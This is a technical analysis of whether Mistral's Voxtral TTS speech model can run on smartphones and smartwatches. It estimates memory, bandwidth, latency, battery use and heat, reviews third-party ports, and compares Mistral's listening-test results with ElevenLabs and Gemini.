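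The 70-millisecond figure also excludes the time it takes to load the model. A server loads the parameters into memory and records its CUDA graphs once, then handles requests for days, but a phone has to load the parameters whenever the app starts. If the phone's storage delivered 2 gigabytes a second, loading the three-gigabyte version that Stock described would take 1.5 seconds, before the 680 milliseconds began. The app could keep the model in memory afterwards, but phones often close background apps to free memory, and one that occupies three gigabytes is an obvious candidate. Someone who only occasionally asks for a spoken reply might therefore wait for the model to load nearly every time, while someone listening to a long article would wait once.

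## Can Voxtral TTS run in real time on a smartphone?

A few of the most powerful phones could probably run Voxtral TTS in real time, but nobody appears to have published a test on any phone. A phone with 12 gigabytes of memory has room for a 4-bit version, and the fastest phone chips can in principle read the parameters about twice as fast as real-time speech requires. Cheaper phones lack the memory, the speed or both. The software is also immature. A 4-bit version ran slower than real time on a desktop computer with three times the memory bandwidth of a phone.

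### Memory

The released 16-bit weights take up about 8 gigabytes, as much memory as an iPhone 17 has in total, so any phone version has to start with quantisation. Developers have already done this, and the 4-bit file from TrevorJS is 2.67 gigabytes. It stores each parameter as a whole number from −8 to 7, with one scale for every group of 32 parameters. If the scale is 0.01, every original value between −0.035 and −0.025 is stored as −3 and read back as −0.03. Each group takes 16 bytes for the whole numbers and 2 for the scale, which works out to 4.5 bits per parameter.

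TrevorJS compressed the backbone, the flow-matching transformer, the table of text vectors and the layer that scores the semantic codes. The codec's decoder, the vectors for the audio codes and some small scaling layers are stored at 32 bits. The compressed parts have about 3.8 billion parameters and should come to 2.15 gigabytes, which leaves roughly half a gigabyte of the file for the uncompressed parts. Storing those at 16 bits, as Mistral's release does, would make the file about a tenth smaller, probably with no audible difference.

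Another conversion of Mistral's weights, for the speech program CrispASR, takes up 2.4 gigabytes at 4 bits, 4.3 at 8 bits and 8.2 at 16 bits. All three versions keep the semantic code patterns and the preset voices at 32 bits. The 4-bit file is the default, and its developer says it fits comfortably in 8 gigabytes of memory.

The model also needs working memory. For every position in its input and output, the backbone keeps intermediate results in each of its 26 layers: two vectors of 1,024 numbers, at 2 bytes a number. That is

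26 × 2 × 1,024 × 2 ≈ 106,000 bytes per position.

A 10-second voice sample, a text and two minutes of generated speech take up about 2,000 positions, or 0.2 gigabytes. With some space for calculations, the total is around 3 gigabytes, the figure Pierre Stock of Mistral gave VentureBeat. It could be somewhat higher. A different speech model of similar size, described below, has a 2.1-gigabyte file and used 3.0 gigabytes at its peak. With the same overhead, TrevorJS's version would need about 3.5 gigabytes.

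These totals are hard to reconcile with the official server instructions. Mistral recommends a GPU with at least 16 gigabytes of memory, and vLLM's setup recipe, *mistralai/Voxtral-4B-TTS-2603*, specifies 24. In vLLM's reference run on an RTX 4090, a gaming card, the stage that generates the codes used 18.95 gibibytes and the decoder used 1.55. (A gibibyte is about 7% larger than a gigabyte.) The 16-bit weights account for only about 7 of the 18.95 gibibytes.

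The other 12 gibibytes are probably almost all reserve. When vLLM starts, it normally takes a fixed share of the GPU's memory and uses what the weights don't fill to store intermediate results, so that it can handle many requests at once. At 106,000 bytes per position, this reserve would hold about 120,000 positions, or more than two and a half hours of speech. A phone with one listener doesn't need it, so the 24-gigabyte requirement isn't evidence against running the model on a phone.

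How much memory a phone can spare is less certain. The iPhone 15 has 6 gigabytes, the iPhone 17 has 8, and the iPhone 17 Pro and Samsung's Galaxy S26 have 12. Many cheap Android phones have 4 or 6. No app can use all of a phone's memory. iOS shuts down an app that exceeds its limit. Apple's developer documentation doesn't give a figure for that limit, but it describes a permission that raises it on some devices. Developers who deliberately crashed test apps on older iPhones found limits of roughly half to two thirds of the phone's total memory.

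If the same share holds for newer iPhones, an app on an iPhone 17 could use 4 to 5 gigabytes of memory. The 4-bit version would fit, but the 8-bit version probably would not. Even the 4-bit version would be borderline on an iPhone 15.

Android limits each app's heap, the memory for objects created by Java or Kotlin code, according to Google's documentation. The limit is far below 3 gigabytes, but speech engines written in C++ or Rust allocate their memory outside the heap, so in practice they are limited by how much memory the phone has free. On a phone with 4 gigabytes of memory, a 3-gigabyte model would leave so little that Android would start closing other apps almost at once, which rules out Stock's claim of "any smartphone".

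An app can save a little memory by leaving part of the model file in storage. According to its Hugging Face page, an Android app that runs Google's language model Gemma 4 E4B maps the 3.7-gigabyte file into its address space and fetches entries from the vector tables only when it needs them. Even so, its developer recommends a phone with 12 gigabytes of memory.

In Voxtral TTS, the equivalent table has 403 million parameters, or 0.23 gigabytes at 4.5 bits each. The model's other parameters have to stay in memory because it uses them for every frame, and phone storage is at least ten times too slow to read them from each time.

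### Estimating the speed

For a single listener, memory bandwidth is usually the main limit on speed, because the chip must fetch nearly every parameter from memory for each frame and does little arithmetic with each one. The following figures are estimates based on TrevorJS's 4.5 bits per parameter.

The backbone uses 3.0 billion parameters per frame, or 1.69 gigabytes. The flow-matching transformer has 390 million parameters, or 0.22 gigabytes. That is far too much for the small, fast memory inside a phone chip, so the chip has to fetch the parameters again for each of the eight steps, which adds 1.76 gigabytes. With 12.5 frames a second, the required bandwidth is

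(1.69 + 1.76) × 12.5 ≈ 43 gigabytes a second.

The codec's decoder and the stored intermediate results add a few more gigabytes a second. This estimate assumes the program batches the two guidance passes in each step. If it ran them separately, it would need about 65 gigabytes a second.

Other settings change the requirement considerably:

| Precision | Flow-matching steps | Bandwidth for real time |
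|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 8 | 153 GB/s |
| 8 bits (8.5 with scales) | 8 | 81 GB/s |
| 4 bits (4.5 with scales) | 8 | 43 GB/s |
| 4 bits | 4 | 32 GB/s |
| 4 bits | 3 | 29 GB/s |

Cutting the steps from eight to three reduces the required bandwidth by only about a third, because the backbone still has to run once per frame. Fewer steps also lowered quality in the *Voxtral TTS* paper's tests. CrispASR takes seven steps because its solver uses eight points in time, which have seven intervals between them. This lowers the requirement to about 40 gigabytes a second.

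The peak bandwidth of a phone follows from the type of memory and the width of the connection to it. Dividing the requirement by the peak gives the lowest real-time factor (RTF) the hardware could reach if the software wasted nothing:

| Chip | Peak bandwidth | Lowest RTF, 8 steps | Lowest RTF, 3 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snapdragon 8 Elite (high-end Android) | 85 GB/s | 0.51 | 0.34 |
| Apple A19 Pro (iPhone 17 Pro) | 77 GB/s | 0.56 | 0.38 |
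| Apple A17 Pro (iPhone 15 Pro) | 51 GB/s | 0.84 | 0.57 |
| Budget chip with 32-bit LPDDR4X memory | 17 GB/s | 2.5 | 1.7 |

On a budget phone, a minute of speech would take at least two and a half minutes to generate, whatever the software. Stock's claim of real-time speed on "super old chips" cannot be true of phones with memory this slow if the model runs at 4 bits and eight steps. He may have meant old laptops or desktop GPUs, many of which have more memory bandwidth than a new phone.

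The H200 in Mistral's benchmark has 56 times the bandwidth of the best phone in the table, but it reached only about 29% of the speed its bandwidth allows. At the same efficiency, the Snapdragon would have an RTF of about 1.7. A phone would probably be more efficient than that, because each calculation takes longer and the fixed delay before it is a smaller share of the total time. To run in real time, the Snapdragon would need about 51% efficiency and the A19 Pro about 56%.

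Arithmetic is a smaller obstacle. Generating one second of speech takes about half a trillion operations (260 billion multiplications and as many additions), and the GPU in a recent high-end phone can do a few trillion a second. The phone's CPU is much slower at this work, so an app that ran only on the CPU might fail to generate speech in real time even with enough bandwidth.

### The wait before the first sound

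Before it generates the first frame, the backbone has to process the voice sample and the text. A 10-second sample has 125 frames, and 500 characters of English make about 125 tokens. Each of these 250 positions needs one multiplication and one addition for each of the backbone's 3 billion parameters:

250 × 3 billion × 2 = 1.5 trillion operations.

The chip handles these positions in parallel, so the speed depends on arithmetic rather than bandwidth. An H200, which Nvidia rates at nearly 1,000 trillion operations a second at 16 bits, could do this in a couple of milliseconds. Assuming, without a measurement, that a phone manages one trillion operations a second with compressed weights, it would need 1.5 seconds.

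An app can halve this delay by saving the backbone's results for a preset voice, in a file of about 13 megabytes for a 10-second sample. TrevorJS's preset voice files are much smaller, at 50 to 200 kilobytes each, because they contain only the input vectors, which the backbone still has to process. The app could also shorten the delay by starting with the first sentence instead of the whole text.

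| Input to process | Operations | Processing time | Time to first audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voice sample and 500 characters | 1.5 trillion | 1.5 s | About 1.9 s |
| 500 characters, with a saved voice | 0.75 trillion | 0.75 s | About 1.2 s |
| First 80 characters, with a saved voice | 0.12 trillion | 0.12 s | About 0.5 s |

The last column adds 0.4 seconds for a first chunk of five frames, on a phone that only just keeps up with playback. It excludes decoding and the time to load the model. Simply scaling up Mistral's 70 milliseconds gave 680 milliseconds for such a phone, which it can achieve only if the app saves the voice and starts with a short piece of text. However, splitting the text prevents the model from adjusting the tone of the first sentence to suit what follows.

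### Measured runs outside the data centre

TrevorJS tested the 4-bit version on an Nvidia DGX Spark, a small desktop computer for AI developers, using the sentence "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog". The Spark uses the same type of memory as high-end phones, but its much wider connection carries 273 gigabytes a second.

| Flow-matching steps | Measured RTF | Time per frame | Time if bandwidth were the only limit |
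|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.61 | 129 ms | 13 ms |
| 4 | 1.24 | 99 ms | 9 ms |
| 3 | About 1.0 | 80 ms | 9 ms |

With the full eight steps, a computer with more than three times the memory bandwidth of any phone in the table above could not keep up with playback. It took about ten times as long as its bandwidth required, so the software must have caused most of the delay. Cutting the steps from eight to four saved 30 milliseconds, or more than 7 per step, although reading the parameters for one step should take less than 1 millisecond. Similarly, overhead took most of the time in Mistral's own test without CUDA graphs.

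For portability, TrevorJS's program runs its calculations through WebGPU, a standard that works in web browsers and on GPUs from many manufacturers, so it cannot use every shortcut a particular chip offers. TrevorJS had already batched the guidance passes and merged some of the larger calculations. The nine-word sentence lasts only about three seconds, so any fixed start-up work may have made the result look worse than a longer test would. Even so, if the tenfold gap were the same on a phone, this code would take more than five seconds to generate each second of speech.

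A better result comes from *Breeze TTS 2*, a speech model with about 3 billion parameters. A developer called mchen04 compressed it for Apple computers and published the compressed version on Hugging Face as *Vireo TTS 3B*. Its structure is similar to Voxtral's. Both models generate 12.5 frames per second of audio. For each frame, Vireo makes one pass through a backbone and then 15 passes through a smaller network that supplies the detail.

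On a MacBook Pro with an M2 chip and 16 gigabytes of memory, it had a median RTF of 0.87, and the first audio arrived after 285 to 322 milliseconds. So when the software suits the chip, a speech model of nearly this size can run in real time on a laptop with 100 gigabytes a second of memory bandwidth.

The same developer also tested a 16-bit version, which had an RTF of 2.44. Compression made the weights 2.8 times smaller and the model 2.8 times faster, as expected if bandwidth limits speed. mchen04 also concluded that it does. In that case, the compressed version would have an RTF of about 1.1 on an iPhone 17 Pro, slightly slower than real time, and about 1.0 on a phone with the Snapdragon.

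The laptop result is optimistic for several reasons. mchen04 reported the fastest of three runs for each test and called it a best case. mchen04 also pruned the compressed version, removing the parts of some layers that contributed least, and nobody seems to have done this for Voxtral TTS. One mode that uses strong guidance throughout the model ran at an RTF of 1.10, slower than playback. Voxtral TTS applies guidance only in its flow-matching transformer, which takes less computation, but it does so for every frame.

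The closest measurement on an actual phone is for text generation. Gemma 4 E4B generates 18 to 22 tokens a second on a Galaxy S26 Ultra, according to the same Android app's page on Hugging Face. The model uses roughly four billion parameters for each token (the "4B" in its name), so the phone processes 72 to 88 billion parameters a second. For each frame, Voxtral TTS needs 3.0 billion for the backbone and 8 × 0.39 billion for the flow-matching steps. That adds up to 6.1 billion per frame, or 76 billion a second to run in real time.

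By this comparison, the S26 Ultra would generate speech at an RTF of between 0.87 and 1.06, around the threshold for real time. Using three steps instead of eight would lower the RTF to between 0.6 and 0.7. But Google compressed some of Gemma's layers to 2 bits, so the phone reads less data per parameter, and Google's software for running language models on phones is mature. Voxtral TTS has no equivalent, so its actual RTF would probably be higher at first.

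Older hardware is much slower. The developer of CrispASR warns that transcription models with at least 28 layers can take more than 100 seconds to process one second of audio on old dual-core processors. Voxtral's backbone has 26 layers, but they are wider than is typical for those models, so it would hardly be faster. Stock's "super old chips" therefore cannot include such processors.

iPhones can already run other speech models. heise online's *Echovo brings AI speech synthesis entirely to the iPhone* describes a free app that uses Qwen3-TTS, from the Chinese company Alibaba, and can also clone voices. The sizes of Qwen3-TTS on offer for local use are 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, less than half of Voxtral's. Kyutai's much smaller Pocket TTS reached an RTF of 0.13 on an iPhone 17 Pro Max, as reported in *pocket-tts for Apple Core AI*, a page on Hugging Face. On the same phone, a different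 software route for the same model gave an RTF of 0.40. A factor of three from software alone is more than enough to decide whether Voxtral TTS would keep up.

### Software for iPhones and Android phones

Mistral recommends vLLM-Omni, which is for servers. Anyone building a phone app has to start from a port by an outside developer.

CrispASR looks like the most direct route on both iPhones and Android phones. It is a single C++ program that doesn't need Python, which is awkward to include in a phone app. It can run on ordinary processor cores, on Apple GPUs through Metal, and on other GPUs through Vulkan, which most recent Android phones support. The project provides code for connecting it to mobile apps, and its companion app, CrisperWeaver, already runs on phones, but that app transcribes speech. Support for Voxtral TTS is recent, since a copy of CrispASR's documentation from May 2026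 does not include it among the eight speech generators. There are no published speeds for it on a phone.

Compressed weights can also slow a program down, because the chip has to unpack them before using them. When CrispASR's developer ran a 4-bit version of the transcription model MiMo on an M1 Mac, it took about three seconds to process each second of audio, which the developer attributed to the unpacking. A fast port of Voxtral TTS would have to unpack the weights in the same step as the multiplication.

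TrevorJS's port also runs in a web browser, entirely on the user's device. The model file is split into six pieces of up to 512 megabytes because browsers limit the size of a single block of data. Chrome on Android and Safari on recent iPhones support WebGPU, so a phone could in principle open the demonstration page. But the page needs about 3 gigabytes of memory and is likely to crash, because phone browsers usually give a page less memory than an app gets. The port was also slow on the DGX Spark, which is another reason to doubt that it would work well in a phone browser.

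MLX-Audio, a library built on Apple's machine-learning framework, supports Voxtral TTS on Macs and can compress models to between 3 and 8 bits per weight. The ready-made version it links to uses 16 bits per weight, so users have to compress it themselves. At 3 bits, plus half a bit for scales, the memory bandwidth needed for real time would fall to about 34 gigabytes a second, though the loss in quality is unknown.

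The MLX Audio documentation refers iPhone developers to a separate package in Swift, Apple's programming language, but doesn't list the speech models it includes. If Voxtral TTS is missing, someone would have to translate the Python code into Swift, which an experienced developer could manage. The Rust library any-tts can also load Voxtral on Apple GPUs and might be another starting point.

ExecuTorch, PyTorch's system for running models inside apps, works on both iOS and Android. PyTorch has published an example with Voxtral Realtime, but that model transcribes speech, so the example doesn't provide a fifth route for Voxtral TTS. PyTorch lists Voxtral Realtime for Linux, macOS and Windows only, and the model's 4-bit version still takes 5 to 6 gigabytes. PyTorch's Android apps use smaller transcription models, such as Nvidia's Parakeet with 0.6 billion parameters.

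| Software | Voxtral TTS on a computer | Voxtral TTS on a phone |
|---|---|---|
| CrispASR | Yes | Possible on both systems, no published run |
| TrevorJS's port | Yes, including in a browser | Possible in a browser, likely to run out of memory |
| MLX-Audio | Yes, on Apple silicon Macs | Swift package for iPhones, support unclear |
| ExecuTorch | No, only the transcription model | No |

### Heat, battery and download

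Published speeds for phones usually come from short tests in good conditions. The Pocket TTS figures, for example, come from an iPhone that was charging and not yet warm, and they exclude the time to load the model. A phone has no fan, so after some minutes of heavy work it slows its chip to stay cool (throttling). This matters for Voxtral TTS because it has so little margin. If a phone starts with an RTF of 0.9 and slows by a fifth, its RTF rises to 1.13.

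What happens next depends on how long the speech is. To play a recording of length L without a pause, a device that is slower than real time has to start generating early, by

head start = (RTF − 1) × L.

At an RTF of 1.13, a five-second reply needs a head start of about 0.7 seconds, which many users would accept, while two minutes of speech needs about 16 seconds. At an RTF of 2.5, the best a budget phone could do, the five-second reply needs a head start of 7.5 seconds. Short answers are therefore practical on more phones than audiobooks are, and they also finish before the phone gets hot.

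Other apps on a phone would compete with Voxtral TTS for the chip and memory. On the Hugging Face page *Qwen3-4B*, the developer mlboydaisuke reports that this text model, whose 2.47-gigabyte 4-bit file is close in size to that of Voxtral TTS, ran at 28.9 tokens a second on a Mac, but only a quarter of that while another heavy task was running. The page includes the note "Not measured on a phone." A navigation app that speaks directions while it draws a map would face the same competition on a smaller chip.

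Nobody seems to have measured the power that Voxtral TTS draws on a phone, but it might be roughly 3 to 5 watts. Reading one bit from phone memory takes around 5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), so reading 43 gigabytes a second would take about 1.7 watts. The GPU and the rest of the chip would draw the remainder.

A 5,000 mAh battery, typical of a large Android phone, stores about 19 watt-hours. An hour of continuous speech, such as articles played on a long commute, would then use roughly 15 to 25% of a full charge with the screen off, enough for the user to notice. Ten ten-second replies to occasional questions would use less than 1%, which the user would not notice.

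The download is a smaller problem. The 2.67-gigabyte file downloads in about seven minutes at 50 megabits a second and fills about 2% of the storage on a 128-gigabyte phone. Most apps would fetch it over Wi-Fi after installation, since the download could use up a small mobile data plan.

Reloading the model after the phone has closed the app could be a bigger nuisance, and may take longer than the 1.5 seconds estimated earlier. The 2.1-gigabyte *Vireo* weights took 2.2 seconds to load on the MacBook in one test and 4.3 seconds in another. The first sentence after a fresh start also took longer, at 529 milliseconds. On a phone, there might therefore be a delay of three to five seconds before speech starts.

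## Can Voxtral TTS run on a smartwatch?

No smartwatch on sale in December 2026 is likely to run Voxtral TTS at a useful speed. The smallest published version might just fit in the memory of an Apple Watch Series 12, but it is too big for a Pixel Watch 5 or a Galaxy Watch9. Even if it fit on the Galaxy, it would take at least 26 seconds to generate ten seconds of speech.

### Current watches

| Watch | Chip | Memory | Storage | Battery |
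|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple Watch Series 12 | Apple S11 | 4 GB | 64 GB | Not published |
| Google Pixel Watch 5 | Snapdragon W5 Gen 2 Accelerated | 3 GB | 64 GB | 332 or 465 mAh |
| Samsung Galaxy Watch9 | Snapdragon Wear Elite | 2 GB | 32 GB | 390 or 445 mAh |

Apple's specifications list the chip and storage but not the memory or battery capacity. MacRumors found the 4-gigabyte memory figure in Xcode 27, Apple's software for developers, and reported it in *Apple Watch Series 12 and Apple Watch Ultra 4 Have Increased RAM* (2026). Google lists everything in the table for the Pixel Watch 5 except the memory, which comes from the repair site iFixit. The Galaxy's figures come from *Samsung Galaxy Watch9*, Google's page for customers of its mobile network.

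Watches had less memory than they do now when Pierre Stock of Mistral said in March that the model could fit on one. The Apple Watch Series 11 and the Pixel Watch 4 both had 2 gigabytes. Stock put the quantised model at 3 gigabytes, too large for the memory of either.

### How far the model would have to shrink

The downloadable model has about 4 billion parameters, since Mistral left out the codec's encoder. The number of bits available for each one is

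bits per parameter = 8 × (memory an app can use − working memory) / 4 billion,

with memory in bytes. Every gigabyte left for the parameters therefore allows 2 bits each.

It is uncertain how much of a watch's memory one app could use. The next table is based on half to two thirds of the total, the range that developers found on older iPhones, with 0.2 gigabytes set aside as working memory. The share may well be smaller on watches than on phones.

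| Watch | Room for parameters | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Apple Watch Series 12 | 1.8–2.5 GB | 3.6–4.9 |
| Pixel Watch 5 | 1.3–1.8 GB | 2.6–3.6 |
| Galaxy Watch9 | 0.8–1.1 GB | 1.6–2.3 |

CrispASR's 4-bit file is the smallest published version, at about 2.4 gigabytes. It averages 4.8 bits per parameter because some parts stay at higher precision. It would fit on the Apple Watch only at the top of the range, with less than 0.1 gigabytes to spare. Apple probably intends that memory for other uses. Notebookcheck's *Apple Watch 12 and Ultra 4 get major RAM upgrade* (2026) concludes that the watch needs the extra 2 gigabytes mainly for its new AI features.

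On the other two watches, the parameters would need much heavier compression. A 4-bit parameter can take 16 values, a 3-bit one 8 and a 2-bit one 4. Removing a bit roughly doubles the rounding error. At 1.6 bits, the low end for the Galaxy Watch9, each parameter could take only about three values, −1, 0 or 1 times a scale factor.

Nobody seems to have published a listening test or word error rate for Voxtral TTS at 3 bits or fewer. CrispASR's developer describes the 8-bit file as "higher quality" than the 4-bit one but gives no measurements. Further compression would probably make the speech worse, and errors could build up because each frame becomes input for the next. Microsoft's BitNet language models work with three-valued parameters, but Microsoft trained them that way from the start, and compressing a finished model that far is much harder. Anyone with a laptop could test Voxtral TTS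 at these compression levels, since the device doesn't affect the quality of the speech.

### Reading the parameters from storage

All three watches have ample storage for the model. A developer on Apple's forum, in *watchOS architecture requirements*, cites a 75-megabyte limit for Apple Watch apps, so an app would have to download the parameters after installation. Leaving them in storage and reading them as needed would be far too slow.

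Some large language models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. Voxtral TTS is not one of them: Mistral's documentation lists all 4 billion as active. Every frame has to pass through all 26 layers of the backbone, which take up 1.69 gigabytes in the 4-bit version. For real-time speech, the watch would have to read

1.69 × 12.5 ≈ 21 gigabytes a second.

The Pixel Watch 5 and the Galaxy's chip both use eMMC, a type of flash storage that can deliver at most about 0.4 gigabytes a second. At that speed, each 80 milliseconds of sound would require a 4.2-second read of the backbone, so a ten-second reply would take almost nine minutes. Even with storage ten times as fast, each second of speech would take about five seconds to generate.

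The watch also can't read a layer once and use it for several frames, because it can't start a frame before the previous one is complete. Keeping most of the backbone in memory wouldn't solve the problem either, because eMMC can supply only 32 megabytes in 80 milliseconds, or about 2% of the backbone. The other 98% would have to be in memory already.

### Speed if the model did fit

The Galaxy Watch9 is the easiest to assess because its chip has published memory specifications. Qualcomm's product brief, *Snapdragon Wear Elite Platform*, lists a 16-bit connection to LPDDR5 memory at "4.2 GHz". The peak bandwidth is 8.4 gigabytes a second if that figure is the data rate, or 16.8 if it is the clock speed, because the memory transfers data twice per cycle.

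The 4-bit model needs about 43 gigabytes a second of memory bandwidth to generate speech in real time. Its real-time factor (RTF) would be at least 5.1 at the lower bandwidth and 2.6 at the higher one, so ten seconds of speech would take at least 51 or 26 seconds to generate.

Qualcomm's own figures give a similar result. Android Authority reports that the company says the Wear Elite can run AI models with up to two billion parameters and generate up to 10 tokens a second. If both limits apply to the same model, the chip can process 20 billion parameters a second. Voxtral TTS needs 76 billion for real-time speech, so its RTF would be 3.8. At 4.5 bits per parameter, even a two-billion-parameter model would take up more than half of the Galaxy Watch9's memory.

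Compressing Voxtral TTS to 2 bits would lower the required bandwidth to 19 gigabytes a second, still above the chip's peak. Also cutting the flow-matching steps from eight to three would lower it to 13, which is theoretically feasible at the higher bandwidth, but both cuts would make the speech worse. These figures also assume no software overhead, which took up most of the time in the tests on larger computers. The processor managing the work has only one fast core, a Cortex-A78C at 2.1 gigahertz, according to SamMobile (2026).

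The Pixel Watch 5 would almost certainly be slower than a watch with the Wear Elite. Qualcomm says the Wear Elite has up to five times the processor performance and seven times the graphics performance of the W5+ Gen 2, a close relative of the Pixel's chip. Google's "Accelerated" version has a 12% faster processor, according to Droid Life.

Apple does not publish the memory bandwidth of the S11. According to Notebookcheck, the chip has two efficiency cores and a single-core GPU, with the same architecture as the A20 Pro, a recent iPhone chip. To generate speech in real time, the S11 would need more than half the memory bandwidth of an iPhone 17 Pro, which seems unlikely in a chip with so few cores.

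### Battery and heat

Nobody appears to have measured how much power Voxtral TTS would draw on a watch. The estimate for a phone was 3 to 5 watts while generating speech in real time, or 3 to 5 joules per second of speech. A slower chip would draw less power for longer, so the energy per second of speech might be similar.

Apple's battery capacity has to come from an older model, the 46-millimetre Series 10, which stores 1.266 watt-hours according to MacRumors' *iFixit Shares Apple Watch Series 10 Teardown* (2024). The Series 12 has a larger battery, according to Brecher's *Apple Watch 12 und Ultra 4 Teardown zeigt Akku- und Reparatur-Upgrades*. The other capacities below assume the Series 10's voltage of about 3.87 volts. Samsung's *Introducing the Galaxy Watch9 and Galaxy Watch Ultra2* (2026) gives 800 mAh for the Ultra2, the largest battery here.

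| Watch | Battery | Speech from a full charge at 4 joules a second |
|---|---|---|
| Apple Watch Series 10, 46 mm | 1.27 Wh | 19 minutes |
| Pixel Watch 5, 41 mm | 1.28 Wh | 19 minutes |
| Galaxy Watch9, 40 mm | 1.51 Wh | 23 minutes |
| Pixel Watch 5, 45 mm | 1.80 Wh | 27 minutes |
| Galaxy Watch Ultra2 | 3.10 Wh | 46 minutes |

A smartwatch battery would be able to power occasional use. A ten-second reply takes 40 joules, or about 0.9% of the smallest battery in the table. Ten replies a day would use 9%, while an article that takes 20 minutes to read aloud would empty it.

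A watch that ran the model in real time would also get hot. Google says the smaller Pixel Watch 5 lasts up to 30 hours, which implies an average draw of about 43 milliwatts, and 4 watts is more than 90 times that. The 40-millimetre Galaxy Watch9 weighs 31 grams without its strap, and at 4 watts it would warm by roughly 10°C in the first minute if little heat escaped. Because the watch sits against the wearer's skin, it would have to slow down almost immediately.

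### What Stock may have meant

Stock probably meant "can fit on a smartwatch" loosely, as a way of saying that the model is small. In February he had used nearly the same list of devices for Mistral's transcription model, which is about as large and would have had the same memory problem. When he gave VentureBeat a memory figure for Voxtral TTS, he mentioned laptops and smartphones but not watches. SiliconANGLE also left watches out of its list of suitable hardware.

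His words are literally true if he meant storage. A 2.4-gigabyte file takes up less than a tenth of a Galaxy Watch9's 32 gigabytes. But the watch could also store many other models that it could not run.

He might also have had a paired phone in mind. The phone would generate the speech and send it to the watch over Bluetooth, which can easily carry the audio. This is the most practical way to hear a Voxtral voice from a watch without a server, although it requires one of the few phones that might run the model fast enough. It also fits how watch makers divide the work. In *Personal AI, now on your wrist — and beyond* (2026), Qualcomm senior vice president Ziad Asghar writes that wearables have limited power and size and describes AI tasks moving between watch, phone and cloud. But Stock said the model itself could fit on the watch, and no report of the interview mentions a phone generating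 the speech.

There is even less evidence that he meant a future, smaller version. He described a model Mistral had already built. When VentureBeat asked what would come next, he named more languages and dialects, and a model that understands tone of voice as well as words. Mistral has since released a successor, but nobody can download it.

A smaller version could work in principle. At 20 billion parameters a second, the Wear Elite could keep up with a model with Voxtral's design and about a quarter of its parameters, or roughly one billion. At 4.5 bits per parameter, that model would take up 0.6 gigabytes. Mistral has not announced a speech model that small.

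### How watches speak today

Watches already generate some speech locally, using system voices that need far less memory than Voxtral TTS. Apple lists three such features for the Series 12. VoiceOver reads the screen aloud for people who can't see it, and works without a connection. Live Speech speaks text the wearer types. Personal Voice lets Live Speech use an imitation of the wearer's voice, which the wearer first creates on another Apple device, such as an iPhone. Apple also lets other watch apps use the system voices.

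Since the Series 9 in 2023, the Apple Watch has been able to handle simple Siri requests, such as starting a timer, by itself. According to MacRumors, the newer Apple Intelligence features on the Series 12 work only when the watch is paired with an iPhone 15 Pro or later, although the watch itself works with an iPhone 11. This suggests that the phone does some of the computing.

The Pixel and Galaxy watches run Google's Wear OS, which has a similar split. Its screen reader, TalkBack, can speak with a voice stored on the watch. Google's assistant, Gemini, generally needs an internet connection, directly or through the phone, because Google's servers generate its answers. The Wear Elite can run small language models locally, but the uses Qualcomm suggested to Android Authority include smart replies and text summaries, which a watch can display without generating speech.

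## How does it sound next to cloud voices and the smaller models that run on phones?

In Mistral's own blind tests, listeners preferred Voxtral TTS to ElevenLabs' fast model and rated it about equal to ElevenLabs v3, but preferred Google's Gemini voice. In an independent ranking of English voices, Voxtral is level with the fast ElevenLabs model, well below v3, and only slightly above Kokoro, a model with a fiftieth of the parameters that already runs on phones. These results are all for the full system. Nobody seems to have published a listening test of a compressed version, the only kind that fits on a phone.

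### Mistral's listening tests

The *Voxtral TTS* paper describes two sets of tests that Mistral ran. Annotators heard two recordings of the same text without knowing which model made each. They chose the better recording, or marked both as good or both as bad.

The first set compared the companies' standard voices. Mistral used British female, British male, American male and French female voices, and matched each with a rival voice of the same gender and accent. Three native speakers of the dialect judged each pair. Of the 77 texts, 66 called for a particular emotion.

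In one version, the models had to infer the emotion from a line such as "This is the best day of my life!" In the other, Mistral specified the emotion. Gemini got a plain-language instruction and ElevenLabs v3 got a bracketed tag. Voxtral accepts neither, so Mistral gave it a different recording of the same speaker in the right mood. The table shows how often Voxtral won, excluding ties.

| Opponent | Emotion inferred from the text | Emotion requested |
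|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs Flash v2.5 | 58.3% | Not tested |
| ElevenLabs v3 | 55.4% | 51.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash TTS | 37.1% | 35.4% |

Mistral claimed parity with ElevenLabs v3 in its announcement, and these figures support that claim. Mistral didn't mention in the text that Gemini won nearly two thirds of its comparisons.

The second set tested voice cloning against Flash v2.5 alone. Mistral took recordings of two well-known speakers in each of the nine languages and had both models imitate them, using 60 texts. Annotators judged how closely each result resembled the speaker and how natural and expressive it sounded. Voxtral won 68.4% of the comparisons overall, ranging from 49.4% in Dutch to 87.8% in Spanish.

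Mistral doesn't say how many judgements each percentage is based on. If three annotators each judged all 60 texts for both speakers, there were at most 360 per language, for a margin of error of about five percentage points. Dutch was therefore a draw, and French, at 54.4%, may have been one too. With only two speakers per language, one unusually good or bad imitation could also change the result a lot.

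VentureBeat published higher figures from Mistral, 62.8% for standard voices and 69.9% for cloned ones. They probably come from an earlier round of testing, like the 90-millisecond latency in the same article. The paper's figures are better to use because Mistral published them with the test design.

### Where the automatic scores disagree

Mistral also scored the models automatically, by word error rate and speaker similarity. For similarity, a neural network turns the original and the imitation into lists of numbers that describe each voice, which are then compared. A score of 1 is a perfect match. The next table shows both scores beside the cloning test results, ordered from Voxtral's best language to its worst.

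| Language | Voxtral's win rate | Word errors, Voxtral / Flash | Speaker similarity, Voxtral / Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 87.8% | 0.51% / 0.49% | 0.762 / 0.541 |
| Hindi | 79.8% | 4.99% / 5.08% | 0.839 / 0.679 |
| Portuguese | 74.4% | 1.02% / 1.15% | 0.785 / 0.642 |
| Arabic | 72.9% | 2.68% / 2.86% | 0.746 / 0.539 |
| German | 72.0% | 0.83% / 1.08% | 0.721 / 0.489 |
| English | 60.8% | 0.63% / 0.33% | 0.786 / 0.489 |
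| Italian | 57.1% | 1.32% / 0.55% | 0.739 / 0.485 |
| French | 54.4% | 3.22% / 2.26% | 0.587 / 0.378 |
| Dutch | 49.4% | 1.99% / 0.83% | 0.720 / 0.598 |

Voxtral's imitations scored closer to the original voice in every language. Flash made fewer word errors in five of the nine languages, although the difference in Spanish is negligible. The other four of those five are the languages where Voxtral did worst with listeners. Word errors may not be the cause, since even in Dutch the gap is only about one word in a hundred. More likely, the word errors and the listeners' judgments both reflect how well each company's model handles the language.

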